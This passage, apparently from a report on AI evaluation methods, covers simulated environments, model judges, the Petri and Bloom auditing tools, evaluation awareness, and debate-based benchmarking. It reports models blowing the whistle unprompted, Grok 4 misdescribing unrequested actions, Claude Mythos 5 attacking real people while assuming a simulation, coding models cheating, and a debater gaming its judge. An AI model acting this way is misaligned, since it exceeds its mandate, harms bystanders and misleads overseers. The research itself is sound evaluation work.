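Comparing the text of simulated and real replies can therefore miss serious errors, and a model acting as judge may miss them too. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, altered pages from WebShop, a simulated online shop. GPT-4o gave an average similarity score of 0.82 to pages on which the agent was bound to fail because the product it needed was missing, but 0.47 to pages that lacked only irrelevant products.

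Other studies from 2026 compared simulated tools with real ones. *MCP-Persona* tested program-based imitations of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark. It replayed 50 real interactions, restoring the exact starting state each time so that any difference had to come from the imitation. The imitations' responses were about three times as similar in wording to the real ones as those of a weak baseline, which returned generic error messages.

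*Gecko* (2026) tested whether a judge can tell from simulated tool responses if an agent has completed its task. The judge recognised 96.7% of successes when the tools were real and 91.3% when a model wrote their responses. It recognised 87.5% of failures in both cases. Simulated responses can therefore support a rough verdict even when their details are wrong.

Some benchmarks have no real tools to compare with. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), a model writes the tool outputs, and a judge checks whether they support the agent's answer. An answer can pass this check and still be false because the outputs are invented.

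### From one step to fifty

Even a very accurate simulator can make mistakes over a long interaction. If it has a 98% chance of being right at each step and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. GlobeBench does not measure how errors accumulate, because it gives the model a correct history for every item. A simulator in use has to build on its own earlier responses, including the wrong ones.

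Real errors are unlikely to be independent. One mistake can cause others, which makes long runs worse. But if mistakes are concentrated in a few runs, more than 36% of runs will be flawless. Many mistakes, such as a wrong price on a product the agent ignores, don't affect the outcome.

Li and colleagues measured the overall effect by letting agents act in a simulator and then repeating the same actions in the real environment. Their trained simulator reproduced about 79% of WebShop's responses exactly. If its errors were independent, only 9% of ten-step runs would be free of them. Yet the actions agents took in the simulator, when replayed in the real shop, succeeded about two-thirds as often as when the agents worked there directly. The main difficulty was inventing realistic search results. For an agent based on GPT-4o, the replayed actions succeeded 56% as often as the agent did in the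 real shop, but nearly as often when the simulator started from real search results.

Similar success rates can hide large errors in a simulator. Huang and colleagues tested an agent based on Qwen3-32B in TextWorld, a collection of text adventures. It solved 97% of the games when it played them directly and 100% in a simulator. But when they replayed its simulator actions in the real games, those actions solved only 49% of the games. Replay is a harsh test, because an agent that saw the real responses could have chosen different actions.

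### J1-ENVS and stable rankings

When researchers can't replay a test in a real environment, they can change the model that runs the simulation and see whether the results hold. *Ready Jurist One* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2025) did this with J1-ENVS, which simulates legal consultations, the drafting of court documents, and civil and criminal trials in China. The tested model acts as a legal adviser, lawyer or judge, while another model plays the clients, opposing lawyers and other participants. Information from real cases limits what these characters can say, and the benchmark compares most results with reference answers, such as the actual judgment.

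Most of the simulations used GPT-4o. Jia and colleagues repeated the test for five agents with Qwen3-32B instead. The agents' scores changed, but their ranking did not.

GPT-4o also rated how consistently the simulated characters behaved, giving scores between 90 and 95 out of 100. People, who saw a smaller sample, gave scores between 74 and 76. Both GPT-4o and the people found little difference between the two simulators, so the choice of model may matter less here than in simulations with fewer fixed facts. The gap between GPT-4o's ratings and people's is a reason not to rely on GPT-4o's alone.

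The stable ranking shows that the order of these five agents does not depend on a quirk of GPT-4o, but both simulators could still be unrealistic. As with AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, the agreement may come from large differences in ability or from a shared bias.

In TextWorld, the simulated ranking of agents mostly matched the real one, but the simulator greatly inflated the weakest agents' scores. Huang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.85 between the two leaderboards. The weakest agent, a very small Qwen model, solved none of the 200 real games but 85 of the simulated ones, so a developer who saw only the simulation would conclude that it could solve over 40% of the games. The next-weakest agent solved 7 real games and 75 simulated ones, which means the simulator ranked these two in the wrong order. GPT-5 solved all 200 games in both settings.

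The simulator was too easy for weak agents, possibly because it left out obstacles or too readily described tasks as finished. Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by training the simulator to lead the agent to the same next decision as the real response would, instead of to match that response's wording. The weakest agent's false successes fell from 85 to 19.

### Succeeding by sharing the simulator's mistakes

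An agent can also do well because it shares the simulator's errors. For example, in a benchmark where models manage an international crisis, the simulator might wrongly make the other side back down after nearly every public ultimatum. A tested model that also overestimates the effect of ultimatums would issue one and achieve peace in the simulation. A model that predicts the effects of diplomacy more accurately would negotiate instead and get a worse result.

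This circularity differs from self-preference because the simulator doesn't need to favour anyone's answers or recognise its own style. The score would be just as misleading if an impartial program counted the wars at the end. Using a different simulator would expose the problem only if the second one did not share the belief. Training an agent in a faulty simulator makes matters worse because, as Saban and colleagues warn, the agent can learn to exploit the simulator's faults.

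Replaying the agent's actions in the real environment can reveal such false successes, but only where a real environment exists and mistakes there would do little harm. In simulations of a war or a financial crisis, designers can at least take some decisions away from the model. The War College's faculty repeatedly had to look up facts such as how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours, and Spahr and colleagues recommend agreeing on such facts before the game. A program could apply those limits, and the model would judge only what the agreed facts do not settle.

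## Petri: models stage and grade tests of a model's conduct

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, for example when it could deceive a user or resist a shutdown. Petri, which Anthropic released as free software in October 2025, uses models to run almost the whole test. An auditor model invents a situation and plays the people and software in it, the tested model responds, and a judge model scores its conduct. The judge has no reference answer, whereas J1-ENVS took its reference answers from the outcomes of real cases.

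### Why conduct has no answer key

Whether an act is right can depend on the situation. Anthropic used Petri to give models routine work in fictional companies, such as summarising documents, with evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some models tried to expose the wrongdoing on their own initiative, and some tried to report companies for harmless acts such as putting sugar in sweets. Whistleblowing could prevent serious harm, but Anthropic considers it generally inappropriate for current models, which often see only part of the evidence and misunderstand it.

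Small changes to the scenario also changed what the models did. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored about 0.25 for whistleblowing in the original scenario, but under 0.05 when its instructions no longer gave it freedom to act independently. One scenario is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

Testing models in many scenarios by hand is slow because researchers have to write the emails, documents and tools, run the models and read the results. Anthropic argues that researchers who can test only a handful of behaviours will probably miss much of what matters.

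Models' answers about how they behave are a poor guide to what they do, though asking them would be cheaper than staging tests. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) compared models' answers to a questionnaire with people's ratings of the models' actual responses. Across five traits, such as caution and wordiness, the average correlation was 0.09.

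### From a paragraph to a score

A Petri test starts with a seed instruction, a short description of what to investigate. One example in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, concerns sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. The auditor uses this description to invent the user and write a system prompt, the standing instructions that the tested model receives before the conversation. It then talks to the tested model over many turns.

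The auditor can also invent tools and write their outputs, which carries the same risk of errors as any simulated environment. If the tested model resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. It can also write the opening words of the tested model's reply. The judge then reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on traits such as deception, sycophancy and power-seeking.

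At Petri's launch, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every scenario once, which produced 362 transcripts per tested model. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each judged all the transcripts, giving each tested model 1,086 scores on each trait. These scores are far from independent, because six come from each scenario.

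The average score depends on which scenarios the designers include. A model that resorts to blackmail whenever it has the chance would have an average blackmail score of about 0.05 if 9 of the 181 scenarios offered that chance, and about 0.20 if 36 did. Anthropic therefore advises readers to compare models with one another instead of treating the scores as absolute. But the choice of scenarios can also change the ranking. If one model lies mainly about its mistakes and another mainly to please users, the model whose kind of lying comes up in more scenarios will score as more deceptive.

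*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool to Petri, measures one behaviour in more depth. A researcher describes the behaviour, and models then analyse the description, write scenarios that might bring it out, act them out and score each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Petri is better for finding unexpected behaviour, and Bloom for estimating how often a known behaviour occurs.

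### Checking the judge against people

Anthropic's announcements of Petri and Petri 2.0 do not compare the judges' scores with human ratings. For Bloom, Gupta and colleagues hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours. Their labels had a rank correlation of 0.86 with Claude Opus 4.1's scores and 0.75 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. With so few transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93.

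These figures may overstate how well the two judges grade, because the team had refined the judging prompt by studying those models' mistakes. The team also chose transcripts from across the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than it would be on conversations that nearly all looked harmless.

Correlation also doesn't detect a constant error. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would still rank them correctly but would put many more of them over the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by grouping the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with the human labels most consistently in the low and high groups.

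In another check, they gave ten copies of Claude models hidden instructions to show a quirk, such as flattery. Bloom distinguished nine from the ordinary model. The tenth promoted itself, but the ordinary model did so just as often. This is good evidence that Bloom detects pronounced traits, though it may miss subtle ones. Results also depended on which model ran the conversations. For one quirk, a steady rise in enthusiasm, the altered and ordinary models differed by about six points when most models ran the conversations, but by only one point when GPT-5 did.

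### The Judge Reliability Harness

Researchers can also test a judge by altering a text and checking whether the judge's verdict changes when it should. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation RAND, built software for this, the *Judge Reliability Harness*, and tested four judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and a Claude model.

Three of the four benchmarks contain written answers. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety, HarmBench covers harmful content, and PERSUADE consists of student essays scored from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected verdict, averaged over all four benchmarks.

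| Version of the text | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, graded repeatedly | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Different spacing or indentation (three tests) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrased | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Lengthened | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Rewritten to reverse the correct verdict | 50.0% | 63.3% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting affect judges more than changes in wording. The HarmBench and PERSUADE results fit that conclusion, but the FORTRESS results suggest the opposite. The judges gave the expected score to only 37.5% of the unchanged essays, so their poor results on reformatted essays may reflect ordinary disagreement about grades rather than the new layout.

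The last row matters most for safety testing. When a rewrite should have reversed the verdict on a FORTRESS answer, the judges reversed it only half the time. But each of these three benchmarks contributed just ten original items, and some expected verdicts may be wrong because GPT-4o mini wrote the altered versions and Gemini 3 Pro checked them, though people also reviewed the results.

The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, is the closest to Petri because its judge reads a record of an agent working through a multi-step task. A model edited 16 transcripts to violate the grading criteria and another 16 to meet them.

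| Judge | Violations missed | Good transcripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Claude Opus 4.5, which was one of the three judges in Petri 2.0, missed the most violations. The difference between five and two out of 16 could easily be chance, so the table does not show which judge is best. People had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts with violations, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered.

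### Do judges share a model's view of itself?

The questionnaire study by Contreras also raises the possibility that judge models rate other models much as those models describe themselves. Each of the 25 models answered 300 questions about its habits 30 times. The models also produced 2,500 responses to ordinary prompts. Judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rated the responses, except those by their own company's models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses. The table shows the correlations between the models' self-descriptions, the judges' ratings and the human ratings.

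| Trait | Self-description and people | Self-description and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Responsiveness roughly means adapting to the user and engaging with the request. On this trait, the judges' ratings followed the models' self-descriptions more closely than people's ratings did (p = 0.04). Differences in length and formatting did not explain the result.

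All three measures might still reflect the same trait, with different amounts of noise. Let a, b and c be the correlations of that trait with the self-descriptions, the judges' ratings and the people's ratings. If nothing else links the measures, the correlation between self-descriptions and people is a × c. Multiplying the other two correlations gives

(a × b) × (b × c) = b² × a × c

which cannot exceed a × c, because b is at most 1. The correlation between self-descriptions and people should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed value of 0.18 is lower, but with only 25 models the shortfall could be chance.

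Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. It appeared on one of five traits, and the p-value is just below the usual threshold, with no correction for multiple tests. The human ratings were also noisy, and correcting for noise in both measures raises the correlation from 0.18 to 0.26.

The judges never saw the questionnaires, so they cannot have based their grades on the models' answers. The judges and the tested models may instead have learned a similar idea of a good assistant. If so, adding more judges would not help.

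Petri's judges can compare what the tested model writes about its own actions with the record of what it did. In Petri 2.0, Grok 4 scored unusually high for deceiving users. Anthropic examined the transcripts and found that Grok 4 often took actions nobody had requested and then misdescribed them. This shows that the judges can detect some false accounts, but it doesn't show how often they miss them.

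### When the tested model recognises the test

A model may suspect that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. This suspicion distorts the result only if it makes the model behave differently from how it would in real use.

Anthropic looked for such effects in its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 by using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and having a judge score the findings. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports these figures and objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changes behaviour. Awareness of a test could make the model's choice better or worse.

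An incident in July 2026 shows why the direction is uncertain. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Believing that nothing is real may therefore make a model behave worse. The researchers recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

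Petri 2.0 includes two measures meant to make its scenarios harder to recognise as tests. Some clues are part of the test, such as giving the model access to secrets, but others are avoidable, such as a user who behaves implausibly. A realism filter checks the auditor's work at each turn and requests a rewrite if something looks unrealistic. Anthropic also rewrote the scenarios to add specific names and places and make the opportunities for misconduct less obvious. On Claude models, the two measures together cut evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. The filter alone cut it by 37.2%, and the new scenarios alone by 21.7%.

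These figures count only suspicions that the models stated, and Anthropic had no firm evidence about unstated ones. The changes also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because some had missed the subtler opportunities. A lower score can therefore mean that a model declined to act or that it missed the opportunity.

Later versions borrow material from real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. They measured how often a judge comparing an audit with a real session mistook the audit for the real one. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. In tests of whether coding models cheat on their tasks, the real material raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8% but did not significantly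 change how often the models cheated. Realism may matter little for this behaviour, or the audits may still have been too artificial to reveal its effect.

Petri 3.0, released later in 2026, has an add-on called Dish that runs the tested model inside the software that developers use for real coding. Meridian Labs explains that the model receives its normal system prompt and tools, while the auditor plays the user. This saves the auditor from inventing many details, but it still has to make the user convincing.

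### One developer's models in every role

Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, ran the conversations and judged the results in Bloom's published comparison of 16 models, which included other Claude models. This arrangement risks self-preference in the judge, which may also treat habits it shares with related models as normal. The auditor may omit situations in which related models misbehave, and the judge cannot correct for those omissions.

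Petri 2.0 reduces this risk by using auditors from two companies and judges from three, but its main charts average the scores over all of them. Separate results for each auditor and judge would help show whether Claude models do better when another Claude model is the auditor or judge.

Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Anthropic says it wants Petri to be independent of any AI lab so that people will see its results as neutral. Independent control of the software and scenarios helps, but whoever runs a test still has to choose which models audit and judge.

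### Comparing models and finding cases to read

Petri lets researchers test an idea about a model with only minutes of hands-on work and cover many more situations than they could build by hand. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. AISI has made it a major part of its testing of whether models would sabotage AI research.

The transcripts are at least as valuable as the scores. If a judge flags a conversation in which a model lies to a user, a person can read the lie and decide whether it matters. False alarms waste some reading time, but missed violations are worse because nobody will look at them unless researchers also read a sample of the low-scoring transcripts.

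Reading the transcripts is especially important when a behaviour is rare. In Petri 2.0, an average deception score of 0.01 over 362 transcripts is a total of about 3.6 points, which could come from four blatant lies or from 36 borderline remarks that each scored 0.1.

A comparison between models is more convincing when it holds under different settings. Gupta and colleagues tested how often four Claude models favoured options linked to themselves, and repeated the test under different settings. They measured the consistency of the ranking with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every setting gives the same order and 0 when there is no agreement. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluating model reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every setting, so that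 result is fairly secure, but the order of the other three models is not.

In Petri's launch results, overall scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, and the gap between it and the models near 0.44 is large enough to suggest that they behaved differently in these scenarios. Its lead over GPT-5 was slight, and Anthropic acknowledged that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate that it was being tested complicated precise comparisons. When one model recognises tests much more often than another, that may explain the gap between their scores, and running more scenarios of the same kind will not remove this effect.

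## Critique-Resilient Benchmarking: an answer stands until an objection is upheld

Petri has no answer key because the right way to act depends on the situation. A mathematics problem normally has a right answer, but nobody may be able to write it down or check it in a reasonable time. For such problems, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. Models write the questions, answer them and look for errors in one another's answers. An answer counts as correct unless a rival model points out a specific error and adjudicators uphold the objection.

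### Checking one alleged error

Marro and colleagues expect that as models improve, people will become unable to write hard enough questions, confirm a proposed answer key, grade whole answers, or tell a hard question from a badly posed one. But people may still be able to check a narrow claim, such as whether one step in a 50-page proof follows from the previous one, even if they can't feasibly confirm the whole proof.

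A witness is the evidence for such a claim. It shows that an answer is wrong, and someone can check it by reading only a short excerpt of that answer. It might be a counterexample to a lemma, a test case that a program fails, or a contradiction between two lines. The adjudicator examines the witness within a fixed limit on effort, then upholds the claim, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. Marro and colleagues call this bounded verification.

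A valid witness proves that the answer is wrong, but if critics find none, the answer could still be wrong. The method also works only in subjects where a witness can prove an error. It can't be used to judge whether an essay is dull, for example, because no excerpt can prove that.

### From question to verdict

A model can raise three kinds of objection. An incorrectness objection points to a specific error. An obscurity objection points to missing or vague steps that make the answer impossible to check within the budget. An ill-posedness objection points to a flaw in the question itself, such as having two readings with different answers.

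The model that writes a question must also answer it. Every other model may then object to the question or the answer, and a single upheld objection removes the question. This prevents a model from winning with questions that have no answer.

The other models then answer the questions that remain. At this stage only the question's author looks for errors. If the author accepts an answer, the answerer wins at once. If the author objects, the two models debate the objection for up to five turns each, and all the other models vote on it. A unanimous verdict is final. Otherwise, people decide after reading the objection, the witness and the debate. The author wins if an incorrectness or obscurity objection succeeds, or if the other model fails to answer.

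In an invented example, model A asks for how many small primes p the number 2^p − 1 is also prime. Another model objects that "small" has no definite meaning, and the objection succeeds because the answer depends on which primes count as small. A changes the wording to "primes p below 20" and answers 7. Of the eight such primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), only 11 fails. No model finds a fault this time, so the question passes the screening.

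Model B answers 8, arguing that 2^p − 1 is prime whenever p is prime. A objects and gives a counterexample: 2^11 − 1 = 2047 = 23 × 89. If all the judges uphold the objection, A wins and no person sees the case. If one judge disagrees, a person has to check that 23 × 89 = 2047, which doesn't require knowing how to solve the problem.

Model C answers 7 but writes only that a computation confirms it. Model A can object that the answer is obscure and list the cases for which C gives no argument.

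Model D also answers 7, but rules out p = 11 by falsely claiming that 2047 is divisible by 3. If A doesn't find this error, D wins. D also wins if A objects to a sound step instead, because the judges are told to reject an objection that misses the real error.

### Two scores for each model

Marro and colleagues turn the wins and losses into scores with a variant of the Bradley-Terry model, the statistical model behind many Elo-style ratings. A question takes the place of one of the two players:

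P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

Here β is the strength of the answering model, and α + δ is the difficulty of the question. All questions by the same author share α, while δ is how much harder or easier this question is than the author's other questions.

Suppose A has an α of 0.8 and its question about primes has a δ of 0.4, so the difficulty is 1.2. If B has a β of 0.2, its answer has a 1 / (1 + e^1.0) chance of surviving, or 27%. A stronger model with a β of 3.2 has an 88% chance. If an author with an α of −1.0 had written the question and δ were the same, B's chance would have been 69%.

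The fit estimates all these numbers from the outcomes, so nobody has to label questions as easy or hard. But it requires an assumption about how much questions by one author vary in difficulty. Marro and colleagues fixed the standard deviation of δ at 1 and estimated α at about 5.8. The fit therefore tends to attribute difficulty to the author rather than the individual question.

The author's score, α, combines two abilities, writing hard questions and finding errors. When an answer survives, the question may have been easy or the author may have missed a mistake, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Marro and colleagues therefore warn against reading α as a general measure of ability and consider β more meaningful.

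### The experiment

The experiment used four leading models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale) and four much weaker ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Llama 4 Maverick). Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, which made 352 questions. The other seven models tried to answer each question, which gave 2,464 question-answer pairs.

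Models had up to five attempts to write a question that passed the screening. The four leading models succeeded in all 44 areas, but GPT-3.5 succeeded in only eight. Altogether, 271 questions passed, leaving 1,897 pairs.

| What happened | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The model gave no answer | 78 |
| The author accepted the answer | 1,201 |
| The author objected and all judges upheld the objection | 566 |
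| The author objected and all judges rejected the objection | 10 |
| The author objected and people had to decide | 44 |

These published counts add up to 1,899, so there is a small error somewhere.

The human adjudicators had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science. They spent about 90 hours on 186 claims, or about half an hour per claim, including claims from the screening and preliminary tests. They could use any tool, including language models, so some of their rulings may have been influenced by the kind of system being tested.

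The ranking of answerers correlated with results on three mathematics competitions, at 0.85 for AIME 2025, 0.83 for BRUMO 2025 and 0.82 for HMMT February 2025. Scores fitted to some of the questions predicted outcomes on others with 92% accuracy, compared with 65% for always predicting that the answer survives. The ranking changed little when Marro and colleagues altered the instructions for writing questions, although GPT-5.4 was the only adjudicator in that test.

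Marro and colleagues also had each of the eight models replace the human adjudicators in turn. The resulting rankings of answerers correlated with the original ranking at 0.98 to 1, even when GPT-3.5 was the adjudicator.

### A wide gap makes correlation easy

As with AlpacaEval, the correlations are less impressive than they look because the models differ widely in ability. On AIME 2025, four of the eight models scored between 89% and 96%, and the other four between 6% and 20%.

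The rank correlation for eight models is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / 504

A method that ranked the four leading models above the other four, but ordered the models within each group at random, would score an average ρ of 0.76. The squared rank differences would average 10 per group, or 20 in total, which gives 1 − 120/504. The measured correlations are only slightly higher. The competitions may be partly responsible, because the leading models' AIME scores are so close that their true order is uncertain.

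The same gap makes outcomes easier to predict. Predicting that the leading models always succeed and the weaker ones always fail would be right about 80% of the time, by a rough estimate from other figures in the study. Predictions from the fitted scores are right 92% of the time, so the scores contain some information beyond the split into two groups.

The questions were close to saturated for the leading models and did little to separate them. GPT-5.4, which is stronger than all eight models, judged 97% to 99% of the leading models' answers correct. Several of the published sample questions are standard university exercises, such as computing the genus of a given curve. So the experiment tested the method on mathematics that specialists can still check in full.

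### Weak adjudicators had little to decide

People decided only 44 of the 1,897 outcomes, about 2%, so replacing them with a model in those cases alone could hardly have changed the ranking, however bad the model's judgement.

An adjudicator that upheld every objection would have agreed with about 96% of the original verdicts. The totals imply that people upheld about 27 of the 44 objections they judged. Adding the 566 upheld unanimously gives 593 of 618. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3.5 can judge objections well.

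Marro and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 as the standard. It judged only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers correct but agreed with 95% of GPT-3.5's verdicts on critiques. Its agreement with the other models' verdicts ranged from 88% to 96%. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

The F1 scores published with these figures imply that nearly all the agreement was about errors that both models considered real, with at most a few percent about the absence of an error. A model that upheld every objection would do as well on such cases. The check therefore gives little evidence of whether GPT-3.5 can dismiss a bad objection or find errors that nobody has pointed out. GPT-5.4 may also share some mistakes with the models it checked, especially GPT-5.2.

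In one published case, GPT-3.5 got an easy verdict wrong. An answer about operators had confused two norms (ways of measuring size), and the answering model admitted the mistake in the debate. The other five judges upheld the objection, but GPT-3.5 voted to reject it, even though it wrote in its explanation that the objection was valid. Because the vote was not unanimous, the case went to people.

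On the project's website, Marro and colleagues infer that if GPT-3.5 can benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models. Other research gives reasons to doubt that weak models are a good substitute for people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), reading a debate about a scientific or technological discovery raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance.

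Evidence from proof checking is more favourable to weak judges. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared models' verdicts on competition proofs with human grades. Smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than the leading ones, but up to 25% less consistent.

### Errors that nobody finds

The 1,201 accepted answers had only one reviewer each, the model that wrote the question. A model's answer to its own question has to survive review by seven critics, but its answer to another model's question has to survive review only by that model, which may be much weaker. For example, GPT-4o was the only reviewer of the answers to its 37 questions, including GPT-5.2's answers.

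Marro and colleagues looked for missed errors by checking whether surviving answers contradicted each other, since at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs of surviving answers (4.2%). GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 both had surviving answers to 62 questions, and their answers contradicted each other on nine. GPT-5.2 was rarely wrong in this experiment, so GPT-3.5 probably got credit for a wrong answer on about one in seven of those questions.

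Among the four leading models, at most 0.4% of pairs were contradictory. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors will go undetected as models improve. But two answers with the same mistake don't contradict each other, and the experiments on self-preference showed that models often share mistakes. The questions were also so easy that the leading models' answers contained few errors to find.

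On harder mathematics, plausible errors can get past strong critics. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested models on 21 research-level proofs that experts had already judged. A standard review of each whole proof caught eight of the ten invalid ones. The other two made false claims about unfamiliar mathematics look rigorous. Making the model write out each step in detail led it to catch all ten, but also to reject three valid proofs. Every later step can follow correctly from one false claim, so the proof may show no outward sign of the error (*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, 2026).

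The judges can also uphold a bad objection, and no human reviewed the 566 unanimous verdicts that upheld an objection. The judges were told to treat a concession by the answering model as confirmation that the objection was right, so a model that concedes too easily can lose with a correct answer.

Under this scoring, the author also loses nothing by objecting, since the answerer wins whether the author accepts the answer or makes an objection that fails. A model trained to win this game would object to every answer, leaving the judges and people with far more claims to settle. Marro and colleagues let adjudicators reject a critique that contains too many separate claims, but this doesn't stop a model from making one weak claim about each answer.

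Marro and colleagues reply to the general worry about missed errors by making the limitation part of their definition. An answer is correct only relative to certain critics, a certain adjudicator and a certain budget. They see an advantage in this, because stronger critics can later attack the old answers and the scores can be updated without new questions. (DeepFact-Bench, by contrast, keeps an answer key but allows disputes to change it.)

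The reply is reasonable, since conventional answer keys also contain undetected errors and are usually published without saying who looked for them. But readers need to know who the critics were to interpret a score. Surviving objections from GPT-4o means much less than surviving objections from a model that knows the field. Scores from before and after a change of critics are also no more comparable than scores from two different judges.

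### Debate as a method of oversight

The idea of settling a large question by checking a small dispute comes from research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents to argue in front of a human judge and rewarding the winner. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

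One example is a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. One agent names the lemma that contains the first mistake, and the other defends the lemma. They narrow the dispute to a single inference the judge can check.

A dispute over a step-by-step computation can be narrowed very quickly. Suppose Alice reports the result of a million steps, and Bob thinks it is wrong. Alice also has to state the result at the halfway point. If her final result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and Bob says which. They keep dividing the disputed part in the same way. After 20 rounds, only one step remains for the judge to check, because 2^20 is just over a million.

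In the original theory, an honest agent might need an impractical amount of computation to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest agent needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation. The result requires models to write out their reasoning in a form people could judge correctly, given enough time.

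Critique-Resilient Benchmarking uses the same idea to rank models instead of training them, but these guarantees do not apply to it. Its debates do not force the two sides to narrow the dispute step by step, and its critics and answerers can differ greatly in ability. Irving and colleagues warn that the debaters need to be roughly equal, because a much stronger one may be able to tell lies the other cannot refute.

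Experiments on debate have had uneven results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had judges decide whether a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems were correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic raised the judge's macro F1 by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the solution's author, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and adding it made no difference.

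Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the later rebuttals had no measurable effect, so the five-turn debates in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking may add little to the initial objection. Further turns can matter when models train on the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra turn helped a deliberately weakened judge, but one debater began using bold type, capital letters and accusations to persuade it.

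People respond to style too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues showed 369 people debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits the influence of first impressions. Verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers used only rewrites that had swayed at least one model judge.

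Human adjudicators are probably hardest to mislead when the evidence for an objection is a calculation that anyone can check, such as 23 times 89. A detective story, by contrast, requires them to weigh evidence. Writing style can influence them more when the objection is that a step needs more justification.

### When a program can check the proof

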